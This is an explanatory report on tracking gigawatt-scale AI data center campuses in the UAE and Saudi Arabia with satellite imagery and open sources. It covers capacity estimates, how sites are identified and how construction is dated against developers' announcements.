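# Observing gigawatt-scale AI campuses in the Gulf by satellite and open sources

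## The Gulf campuses and the means of observing them

A data center is one or more buildings full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia, and the industry measures their size by the electricity they can draw. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* classifies sites as "hyperscale" from roughly 50 to 100 megawatts (MW) upward. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have announced sites of a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) or more, and crews have begun work on the first parts.

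This many chips can train the most capable AI models, or run finished models for very large numbers of users. States that wanted to limit or pace AI development by agreement would need to know where such sites are, how big they are and what they are used for. For a site in another country, they would have to learn much of this without going inside.

### The UAE: one campus, and a cluster inside it

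Stargate UAE is the first part of the planned UAE-US AI Campus, though news coverage often conflates the two.

Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan and Donald Trump unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would offer 5 GW of capacity on 10 square miles (26 square kilometers) and draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the campus and operates it with American partners. The two governments reserved its computing capacity for American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, and other cloud providers they approve.

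Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) gives the political terms more plainly. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate, the OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank venture that builds data centers in the United States.

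At its full capacity of five gigawatts, the campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The property consultancy JLL puts the data center capacity of the whole emirate of Abu Dhabi at 374 MW, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi data centre leaders unite to meet soaring AI demand* (2026). The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would increase that capacity by more than half.

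Stargate UAE was announced a week after the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 MW going live in 2026. Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a notice on the UAE president's website, lists the partners' roles. G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, Cisco provides security and networking, and SoftBank takes part. The notice also advertises "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers from models that are already trained. The research organization Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of large AI data centers, thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Reuters puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion.

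It is unclear how much of the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi is finished at the end of 2026. *Stargate UAE*, an entry in the commercial directory Data Center Map, gives the third quarter of 2026 as the launch date for the first 200 MW. By June the launch was expected "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). An executive of a state AI company told journalists that work "never stopped" during the war with Iran, and El Colombiano's undated article *Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 MW as nearly finished. On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction with no power running, and neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced a start since then.

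That zero should be read with care because the newest picture behind Epoch AI's entry dates from November 16, 2025. It shows two partly built halls and no clear sign of others. Everything later in the entry is a projection, including 200 MW in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in the first quarter of 2028. The public status of the best-known AI site in the Gulf is therefore based on an image more than a year old and on the companies' silence. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread most of the other 4 GW over several places, while G42 maintains that work on the campus is going as planned.

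The war partly explains the limited disclosure. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target. Data Center Map now shows addresses and coordinates in parts of the Middle East only to paying clients.

Epoch AI relies on the progress of a smaller site in Ajman, another emirate, to judge that of the two buildings in Abu Dhabi, which it considers similar. Khazna Data Centers, which runs 30 data centers totaling 673 MW, announced the 100 MW Ajman site in October 2024, with 20 data halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters. Khazna first planned to start operation in the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

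### Saudi Arabia: large targets, one campus begun

Most of the Saudi plans belong to Humain, a state-backed AI company. Since November 1, 2026, the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has held 51% of it and the oil company Saudi Aramco 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain aims for 1.7 GW across all its sites in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

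Much less has been built so far. At Oxagon, the industrial district of the Neom development on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have started on the first 100 MW of a campus they plan to expand to 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). DataVolt will own and operate the campus. The first phase totals 360 MW, so news reports can correctly describe the site as a 100, 360 or 1,500 MW project, depending on the stage they mean. Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that DataVolt also wants to cut the usual construction time. The first capacity should come into service in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027, and Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW of it, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga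 campus at Neom*.

In October 2026, Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, with an option to double it, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The company has also agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 MW of computing, or about 27,000 chips, but only the first 14 MW should arrive in late 2026. These capacities are small compared with a target of 1.7 GW for 2027.

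Humain's recent loans are more useful to an outside observer than the targets. The state's National Infrastructure Fund is lending up to 1.1 billion riyals for chips that would draw about 25 MW, and up to 1.4 billion riyals for substations, transmission lines and grid connections sized for as much as 1 GW. The chips are housed indoors, but substations and power lines stand in the open, usually well before the halls they feed are full.

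| Site | Announced | Known to be under construction | First capacity due |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW, of which Stargate UAE is 1 GW | 200 MW, in two halls | December 2026, on Epoch AI's projection |
| Ajman, UAE (Khazna) | 100 MW | 100 MW | December 2026 |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia (Humain and DataVolt) | 1.5 GW | 100 MW | From the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Riyadh, Saudi Arabia (Humain) | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | At tender in October 2026 | No public date |

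The announcements in the table total about 6.7 GW, and known construction totals about 400 MW, or 6% of that. The construction figure may well be low, since builders in Abu Dhabi could have started more halls after November 2025 that no public image shows.

### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

The table hides an ambiguity, because "capacity" can mean two things. IT power is the electricity capacity available to the servers and network equipment. Facility power is IT power plus what the site needs for cooling, for losses in converting the current, and for lighting. The ratio between them is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

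peak PUE = facility power capacity ÷ IT power capacity

The word "peak" matters because cooling works hardest on the hottest afternoon, and a site must have enough power for that hour.

A site in Shackelford County, Texas, is a fair example because it also has hot summers. The developer, Vantage, reports 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates about 2 GW of facility power, because the climate is hot and the site's closed-loop cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling. The peak PUE is then 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.43.

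At the same ratio, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi would need about 1.43 GW from its power plants if its 1 GW is IT power. If the 1 GW is facility power, only about 0.7 GW would reach the servers. OpenAI did not specify which it meant when it announced the cluster. Epoch AI treats the figure as IT power.

Computing capacity needs a unit of its own, since chips differ greatly in speed and each generation does more work per watt. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and one H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, that is, simple calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits. For the finished Stargate UAE, Epoch AI projects 4.00 × 10^21 such operations per second:

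4.00 × 10^21 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 2.02 million H100-equivalents

The figure of two million H100s measures computing capacity, and the actual chips will be newer and fewer. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The finished site would equal a tenth of that stock, although the stock will have grown a good deal by 2028.

If "1 GW" is read as leaving 0.7 GW for the servers, the same chips provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 600,000 fewer than under the other reading. That difference is more than twice what Epoch AI expects from the whole first phase (253,000). Epoch AI's projections also work out at about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the first 200 MW and about 2,020 for the completed gigawatt, because it assumes that later halls will get more efficient chips.

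Chip supply also limits computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A powered and cooled hall could therefore be partly empty, and images of its roof would not show this.

### What satellites record

Three kinds of sensor matter for this work, and they differ in what they measure.

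Electro-optical imagery records reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared wavelengths and looks like an ordinary photograph from above. It needs daylight and a clear sky. It cannot show racks or chips under a roof, but images taken before the roof goes on can show the foundations and the layout of the halls.

Thermal infrared imagery records the heat that surfaces give off, and it works at night. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat, so in principle a busy site should look different from a finished but idle one, a distinction that is hard to draw from images taken in reflected sunlight. The sharpest commercial option is SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects roofs, chillers and substations to give useful heat signatures at that resolution, but it lists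 the idea under future research.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out microwave pulses and time the echoes, then combine echoes from many points along the orbit to get the sharpness of a much longer antenna. SAR needs no sunlight and works through cloud. Smooth ground scatters most of the pulse away from the satellite and appears dark, while steel frames, fences and the corners of buildings reflect it back and appear bright, so new structures stand out on bare desert. Radar images have no color and are harder for untrained viewers to read.

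Resolution, the ground distance covered by one pixel, determines what an analyst can make out in a satellite image. The Ajman site, at 100,000 square meters, covers about 1,000 pixels at 10-meter resolution, 400,000 at 50 centimeters and 1.1 million at 30 centimeters.

- At 10 meters, the resolution of the free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, an analyst sees that someone has cleared and marked out a piece of land. On such an image of Ajman from October 2024, the Federation's analyst could make out the perimeter and a dark line across the ground. It took a sharper image a month later to identify the line as the beginnings of a paved road. A cooling unit the size of a shipping container is narrower than one pixel and disappears.
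- At 50 centimeters the same container covers about 24 pixels by 5. The Federation treats this as the minimum for recognizing the parts of a data center: halls, substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers, outdoor units with large fans that reject heat by evaporating water.
- At 30 centimeters the small fans on an air-cooled chiller, a box-shaped unit that rejects heat to the air without evaporating water, come to the edge of visibility. A fan 90 centimeters across spans three pixels. The Federation's guidance is that these fans generally become distinct only in imagery finer than 30 centimeters.

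The improvement in resolution from 50 to 30 centimeters matters because analysts estimate a site's power largely by identifying and counting its cooling equipment. Mistaking a row of chillers for generators will make the estimate wrong.

### Who is looking

Governments have watched one another's installations from orbit since the 1960s. In arms control, the satellites and other remote sensors that a state itself operates to check that others keep an agreement are called national technical means. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union gave them legal standing. It allowed each side to use its own means to verify compliance, and barred both from interfering with the other's or deliberately hiding things to impede verification. The owners of such systems choose where to point them and keep the best results secret. As a result, a government that accuses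 another of cheating may be unwilling to show its proof, and states without satellites have to rely on its claim.

Open-source intelligence is analysis of material that anyone can obtain, such as commercial imagery, permits, company statements and news. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes one example, a database that combines satellite pictures with public permits and other open records. A small team can afford this kind of work. The Federation quotes commercial imagery at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one picture of the 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi would start at about $400. Anyone can check the result, and a government can cite it without revealing what its own satellites can do. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has its own satellite imagery team for the same kind of work.

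Open sources have weaknesses that a state's own satellites do not share. Outside analysts depend on companies that may decline to sell them images, and restrictions in 2026 reduced the supply of Gulf imagery. The Federation also counts the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the less transparent countries, where analysts have to rely more on company statements. At Ajman, some of those statements claimed more progress than the construction had made.

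How much can outsiders learn about a campus like the one in Abu Dhabi, from its existence and age to its power, computing capacity and use? If states agreed to limit what they do with AI, would having so much of the computing in a few enormous, plainly visible buildings help them check on one another?

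## Finding a campus and confirming that it is an AI data center

No public register covers the world's data centers. Some companies publish the locations of their own sites, and commercial directories compile others from permits and news, but these directories have gaps and errors. An analyst therefore usually starts with a tip that points to a region, scans it in free satellite imagery, and buys high-resolution images only of promising plots.

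### From a tip to a plot of land

Epoch AI's researchers get leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media and their own earlier list of chip clusters, according to their *Methodology*. They find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

The best-documented search took place in Mississippi. The researchers learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in the state, and read that some were in Madison County. They looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth, noticed a big area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in to find buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched those in a sharp picture of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

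The researchers needed to know the county to avoid scanning the whole state. They also needed the Indiana building for comparison, because otherwise they would have been unsure what the large buildings they found were for.

When a scan of the region turns up nothing, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search written sources again, and often finds a more precise address in a permit. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started from addresses and used aerial and satellite images to check that each one fell on a building that could reasonably be a hyperscale data center. Standardized designs made this easier. The paper warns that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus, and that the newest sites may not appear in the available images.

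In the Gulf, the tip is often an official announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce placed the campus in Abu Dhabi, an emirate of about 67,000 square kilometers. At the lowest price the Federation of American Scientists quotes, $15 per square kilometer, one set of commercial pictures of the whole emirate would cost about $1 million. In the free Sentinel-2 pictures each pixel covers 100 square meters, so the planned campus comes to:

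26 square kilometers = 26,000,000 square meters
26,000,000 ÷ 100 = 260,000 pixels

At 10 meters per pixel, the campus would fill a square about 510 pixels on a side, or 26 square kilometers, in an emirate of some 670 million pixels. The exact area is uncertain. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives 19.2 square kilometers, or 192,000 pixels. A site of either size would be hard to miss if crews cleared all of it at once.

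Early in construction, the target is much smaller than the planned campus. The Ajman site covers about 1,000 pixels, equivalent to a square of about 32 by 32. Each of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi should have the same 100 MW capacity as the whole Ajman site. If each also takes up a similar area, the two would cover about 2,000 pixels, less than 1% of the planned campus. A patch that size is still visible, but Abu Dhabi has many other building sites of similar size.

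Whether an image can identify a project also depends on when it was taken. A sharp image of the Ajman plot from May 3, 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, which could have belonged to any kind of project. In Abu Dhabi the announcement came first. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to June 9, 2025, which was 25 days after the US and UAE presidents unveiled the campus. The partners named only the emirate, and Reuters still described the exact location as not publicly known in September 2026, but Epoch AI was able to locate the halls.

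### Cooling, generators and a substation

Cleared land alone is weak evidence of an AI data center. Crews have cleared some ground at the Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate: where the US sites stand* reports no large data center under construction there and describes the site as mainly a factory for AI servers and data center equipment.

A finished roof is not much better evidence. Data halls are usually the largest buildings in the area and have flat or gently sloping roofs in white or a pale color, but the same is true of many warehouses. The Federation's rule of thumb is that a building of this size is probably a warehouse if only trucks and loading areas surround it.

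Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators, and a substation. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the building. The generators supply power if the main source fails. The substation lowers the voltage of power from the grid, which nearly every site connects to sooner or later. Some sites also have gas turbines as their main power source. The table combines descriptions by the Federation and Epoch AI with look-alikes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements.

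| Feature | Appearance from above | What an analyst may confuse it with |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes in neat rows, beside the hall or on its roof, with many small fans on top | Backup generators, if the picture is too coarse to show fans; the chillers of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular clusters with large round fan openings | Other fan-topped cooling units; the towers of large commercial buildings |
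| Backup generators | Thin, pale rectangles at regular intervals along the hall, without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks | Shipping containers and mobile storage units |
| Gas turbines | Larger units in rows that face the same way, with stacks that look circular from above | Backup generators; a power plant that serves other customers |
| Substation | An open gray lot with steel frames, boxes and cables | A substation that serves a neighbor; a switchyard, which reroutes power without changing the voltage |

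Cooling is the most informative of these features, partly because analysts can later use it to estimate power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, gave that reason for the group's focus on cooling in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Cooling also helps identify data centers because they have far more of it than typical buildings of their size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10 MW facility fits on about 2,000 square meters, or 5 kW per square meter. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of towers beside a 2,000 square meter building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

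The method can fail when cooling equipment is misidentified or hard to see. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The power estimate was wrong, but the building was still clearly a data center. Amazon's standard design is harder to identify because it has no obvious fans outside, even though it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. This may be why the comparison with Indiana mattered so much in Madison County. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in the same space.

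Generators are easier to confuse with other objects. At Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the backup generators look like pale containers, and a nearby unpaved lot holds white objects that the Federation's analyst took for mobile containers. Position helps to tell them apart, since generators are evenly spaced close to the hall, while containers tend to collect in open lots among parked vehicles.

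The gas turbines at Colossus are more distinctive. Square gray air filters and white-blue shapes like mushroom caps sit beside the exhaust stacks, all in the same orientation. Observers could count the turbines in aerial pictures, which showed 35 in spring 2025, when xAI had permission for 15.

A substation in the United States is easy to recognize, but its customer is hard to identify. The cables to the data hall may run underground, and the Federation warns that power equipment next to a data center may be unrelated to it. In Memphis, the local utility settled the question by publishing a satellite image with two of the substations marked.

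Chillers, generators and a large substation are stronger evidence of a data center together than separately, because each is common at other sites. A hospital has chillers and generators, and a metal smelter has a large substation. Few sites other than data centers have all three at a scale of 100 MW, next to a hall with hardly any loading docks.

### AI, cloud or bitcoin

One of those few is a bitcoin mine, a building full of computers that earn digital currency by repeating a simple calculation. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a mining company's flagship site in Rockdale, Texas, which shows cooling systems and substations like those expected at an AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a U.S. Energy Information Administration count of 137 such mines in the United States, totaling about 10,275 MW, with up to 500 MW at a single site. A miner can tolerate a power cut better than a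 cloud company can, so a lack of backup generators would hint at a mine, but only weakly, because Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

Ordinary cloud data centers, which store files and run websites, have the same three features as AI sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider satellite imagery unlikely to distinguish the two. They think it may be hard to tell even data centers from other industrial buildings this way, and that cooling is the best clue.

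Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run chips specialized for AI and have a shared hardware owner or operator. Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, which makes it hard to confirm that a campus fits this definition. An unusual amount of cooling for the size of the hall suggests AI, but the difference from other data centers is one of degree, and the rest of the evidence has to come from company statements, chip sales and export approvals.

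For Stargate UAE this written evidence is strong, since the partners have named the chips they will install. The visual evidence is weaker because Epoch AI lists the type of cooling as unknown, and its one sharp picture shows only partly complete buildings. The identification therefore rests mainly on the announcement and on the resemblance to Ajman. That resemblance makes sense because Khazna is also developing the first fifth of Stargate UAE, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Epoch AI's researchers reasoned the same way about Amazon in Mississippi, because a company's next building is easier to recognize when the company repeats its designs.

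Epoch AI's definition also affects how many sites there are to find, because as a rule of thumb Epoch treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center. A square campus of 26 square kilometers, about 7 kilometers from corner to corner, would count as one. If the UAE spreads the remaining 4 GW around the country, as Reuters' sources expect, the one announced project will become several data centers, which analysts will have to find and identify separately.

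### What differs in the Gulf

Gulf skies are mostly clear, so clouds spoil few optical satellite passes, whereas they are a serious obstacle in rainy regions. A remote desert plot also has few other large buildings around it that an analyst could mistake for data halls, but this advantage disappears near towns. At Ajman, a housing development was going up nearby, and the local utility already had a power station in a white-roofed building close to the plot. Someone who did not know the building's history could easily have taken it for part of the project.

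Bare ground also makes clearing harder to spot. In Mississippi, cleared land stands out because clearing removes the green cover and exposes the soil. The desert has little cover to remove, so the color changes less. Straight lines are better early signs, such as the perimeter and the unfinished road that the Federation's analyst saw at Ajman.

Electrical equipment is harder to recognize in the Gulf than in the United States. Operators in hot, dry countries such as the UAE may put substations indoors to control the temperature, so the open gray lot typical of American sites may be missing. Epoch AI has seen covered substations in China too, and notes that cables still come out of them. Analysts studying Gulf campuses should therefore look for a plain rectangular building where power lines end, and not mistake it for offices, which tend to be near an entrance or parking lot.

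Power plants may be far from the data halls. The Abu Dhabi campus will get some of its power from nuclear plants, and at least that share will presumably arrive over transmission lines. The absence of turbines in an image of the site therefore doesn't mean that the campus is small or lacks power.

The largest difference between researching American and Gulf campuses is in the public permit records. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner. Many local governments put these files online. The Gulf states have no comparable public databases, so analysts there lack the quickest way to find an exact address and a good source on planned buildings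 not yet under construction.

The substitutes provide less information. Semafor's October 2025 article included a construction photograph from the UAE's state news agency. Such a photograph can be used to check a roof's shape or a steel frame's progress against a satellite image, but the government chose the angle and the day, and it wants the project to look successful. Data Center Map's entry for the first Stargate building places it near Abu Dhabi but gives no capacity or power figures. Tender notices and loans of the kind Humain has announced provide more information about money and megawatts, but little about a site's location.

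### How easy such sites are to find

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it argued that large data centers can be found because the massive chillers they need are hard to hide. The Federation is more doubtful. It says optical imagery is not well suited to identifying data centers "from scratch", without a known location, because the buildings may be too generic and recent sharp images cost too much to buy for large areas. It regards automatic detection as still mostly an idea.

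Epoch AI's record seems at first to support the Federation. Its database opened with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites by August 2026 and 99 by late November, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so on the central estimate more than half of that capacity is at sites it does not describe.

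Several things other than secrecy help explain the missing 54%. Epoch AI compares the sites it has studied with an estimate of all the AI chips sold. It mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and works through the rest roughly in order of size, so researchers haven't got to some of the capacity yet. It says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share. The interval is also wide, so the central figure does not deserve much weight.

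The 46% does not prove the opposite either. Most of the sites entered the database because someone had already mentioned them, so the figure measures how well researchers follow up tips, not how well they find sites without them. Coverage is also uneven between countries. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart that draws on Epoch AI's data, includes 86 sites, of which three are Chinese. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Public records are similarly scarce in the Gulf, though its governments have been keener to advertise their largest projects.

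Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about imagery itself. They conclude that satellites reliably pick out facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence is a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on this single analysis.

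The disagreement with the Federation is smaller than it looks, because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a country. In a region with 20,000 large buildings and one AI campus, a program that never missed a data center but wrongly flagged one large building in a hundred would return the campus and about 200 false alarms. Someone would have to buy sharp pictures to check them all. Even with a program that scores well on sample pictures, analysts therefore still need a tip about where to look.

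The Federation's objections are much weaker for a gigawatt campus. A single hall may look generic, but a gigawatt site is a group of them. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to need ten buildings of 100 MW, each with its own cooling, and few warehouse parks would look like that. Clymer's classifier also stopped missing data centers at about 10 MW, a hundredth of the site's expected capacity.

Construction on this scale also takes a long time. The sites Epoch AI had tracked by its launch took between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of building to 1 GW of facility power. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place about every five days, so an analyst would get around 70 free pictures of even the fastest of these projects before completion, and in the Gulf most of them would be cloudless.

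Electricity supply narrows the search further, because a gigawatt site would need more than twice the power of all Abu Dhabi's existing data centers combined, and new substations and lines to deliver it.

The strongest reason to expect analysts to find a campus is that they will almost certainly get a tip about it. A site that costs tens of billions of dollars needs lenders, contractors, customers and, in the Gulf, American approval for the chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced their largest projects before building much, so analysts rarely have to search without a lead. A tip would be less likely if a government paid for everything itself and wanted no attention.

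The doubts still hold for the smaller Gulf projects. A 100 MW site like Ajman is a small patch in a Sentinel-2 image and may be on the edge of a town, among warehouses and utility buildings. If Khazna had not publicized the project, an analyst with free imagery would probably have seen a construction site and had no particular reason to look closer.

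## Dating construction and the start of operation

Once an analyst has identified a likely AI data center site, archived satellite images can show how construction progressed, because an active building site changes visibly every few weeks. The analyst can compare this progress with the builder's announcements to estimate an opening date. The start of operation is harder to detect, because switching on the servers changes almost nothing that an ordinary satellite camera can record.

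### The stages, and the time left at each

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, data hall planning, foundation work, steel framing, roofing, cladding (the outer wall panels), cooling and substation installation, and commissioning, when engineers test the finished systems. Its norm is 18 to 30 months "from concept to commissioning". It does not say how long each stage takes, but some rough figures are available from Khazna, a G42 company, for its site in Ajman and the first two buildings of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi.

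The table counts the months left until December 1, 2026, in line with Khazna's target for Ajman and Epoch AI's forecast for Abu Dhabi.

| What the site looked like | Ajman | Months left | Abu Dhabi | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing or first digging | October 14, 2024 | 26 | June 9, 2025 | 18 |
| Foundations unfinished | April 3, 2025 | 20 | No public picture | |
| Steel frame nearly complete | August 22, 2025 | 15 | No public picture | |
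| Roof well advanced | November 13, 2025 | 13 | No public picture | |
| Halls partly built | | | November 16, 2025 | 13 |
| Halls enclosed, equipment on the roofs | No public date | | About May 2026, according to Khazna | 6 to 7 |

At Ajman the roof was well advanced 13 months after crews broke ground, about 13 months before the opening. A roofed building looks nearly finished from above, so observers can easily expect it to open sooner than it will. Much of the remaining work is indoors, where crews install the electrical and cooling systems.

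Clearing is the weakest sign of an opening date, since a developer can clear land and then wait for money, power or customers. The foundation stage is short, but it is worth buying a sharp image of the bare foundations before the roof covers them, because the Federation thinks such an image might let an analyst estimate how many rows of server racks the hall will hold.

Installing cooling equipment and substations is the last construction stage that is clearly visible from outside. A hall cannot run at full power without them, so the cooling visible on a given day limits how much of the site can be operating. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* applied this reasoning to xAI's second Colossus site, where satellite imagery suggested 350 MW of cooling capacity against a claimed 1 GW.

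Satellite pictures can show only that an event happened between one picture and the next. The Federation's sharp pictures of Ajman were taken on June 10 and August 22, 2025, so they date the rise of the steel frame to a 73-day interval. Free Sentinel-2 pictures can narrow the interval for a large change such as a roof, but thin steel is hard to make out at their 10-meter resolution. Radar might do better, but the Federation leaves that to future research.

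### Ajman: announcements against pictures

Khazna announced the Ajman project on October 15, 2024, and said it had already "broken ground". The Federation calls the phrase subjective, though it usually means that digging has begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows disturbed ground, so the claim was accurate.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But in a picture from April 3, crews had not finished laying the foundations, and large stretches of the eastern side were still beige ground. The Federation concludes that the steel could not have been finished by April 21.

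That picture was 18 days old when Khazna made its announcement, so the later pictures are stronger evidence. On May 28 and June 10, paler material that looks like concrete slabs was spreading over a dark base layer, probably asphalt or a waterproof membrane. Foundation work was therefore still under way seven weeks after the announcement. By August 22, thin metal supports stood on most of the foundation, but the easternmost part of the hall had none.

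The Federation allows that Khazna's phrase "steel structures" could refer to parts not yet visible at the site, which might include steel that was ready in a factory. The pictures therefore do not prove that Khazna lied, but they do show that anyone who took the announcement to mean that the frame was up would have dated it at least four months too early.

The opening date also moved. Khazna's first target, the third quarter of 2025, would have required a working data center less than a year after ground-breaking, while the Federation's norm is at least 18 months. In April 2025, Khazna gave a new target of December 2026 for what it called the "initial project phase". That is 26 months after ground-breaking and well within the norm, although the norm also includes planning time before digging starts.

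The Federation considers the new date realistic. It suggests that companies may think more about marketing early in a project and correct their estimates as work proceeds. The April 3 image showed unfinished foundations, which already made the original date implausible, so an analyst who had that image would not have needed Khazna's correction to doubt the date.

Certificates need to be read as carefully as press releases. In February 2026, Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers for reliability, announced an award for Khazna's Ajman data center. According to Uptime Institute's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents* (2026), the award confirms that the plans meet its standard and is the first step in a longer process. Constructed facilities receive a separate certificate, which 22 of Khazna's 30 data centers have. That certificate would be much better evidence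 that the Ajman building is finished.

### Stargate UAE: one sharp picture and a forecast

Epoch AI has much less evidence for Abu Dhabi, where its only sharp image dates from November 2025. From that image, it judged that the two buildings were three to six months behind Ajman but progressing faster, and concluded that the two sites would be ready at about the same time.

Some arithmetic makes it possible to check this reasoning. If the Abu Dhabi buildings were three to six months behind in mid-November 2025, they looked the way Ajman had looked between mid-May and mid-August. Ajman had needed 7 to 10 months from ground-breaking to reach that state. Abu Dhabi needed a little over 5 months from the start of clearing, so it was moving about 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast. If it kept that lead until the end, the remaining time would be:

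Six months behind: 18.5 months of Ajman's schedule left ÷ 1.34 ≈ 14 months, or January 2027
Three months behind: 15.5 months of Ajman's schedule left ÷ 1.91 ≈ 8 months, or July 2026

Epoch AI's date falls near the late end of this range. That caution seems right, because a developer that pours concrete quickly may not install electrical equipment quickly.

The weak point of the Abu Dhabi forecast is its reliance on the Ajman date of December 2026. That date is a target set by Khazna, which is the developer in both places and has already missed one target in Ajman. If the Ajman date slips again, the Abu Dhabi forecast loses its basis.

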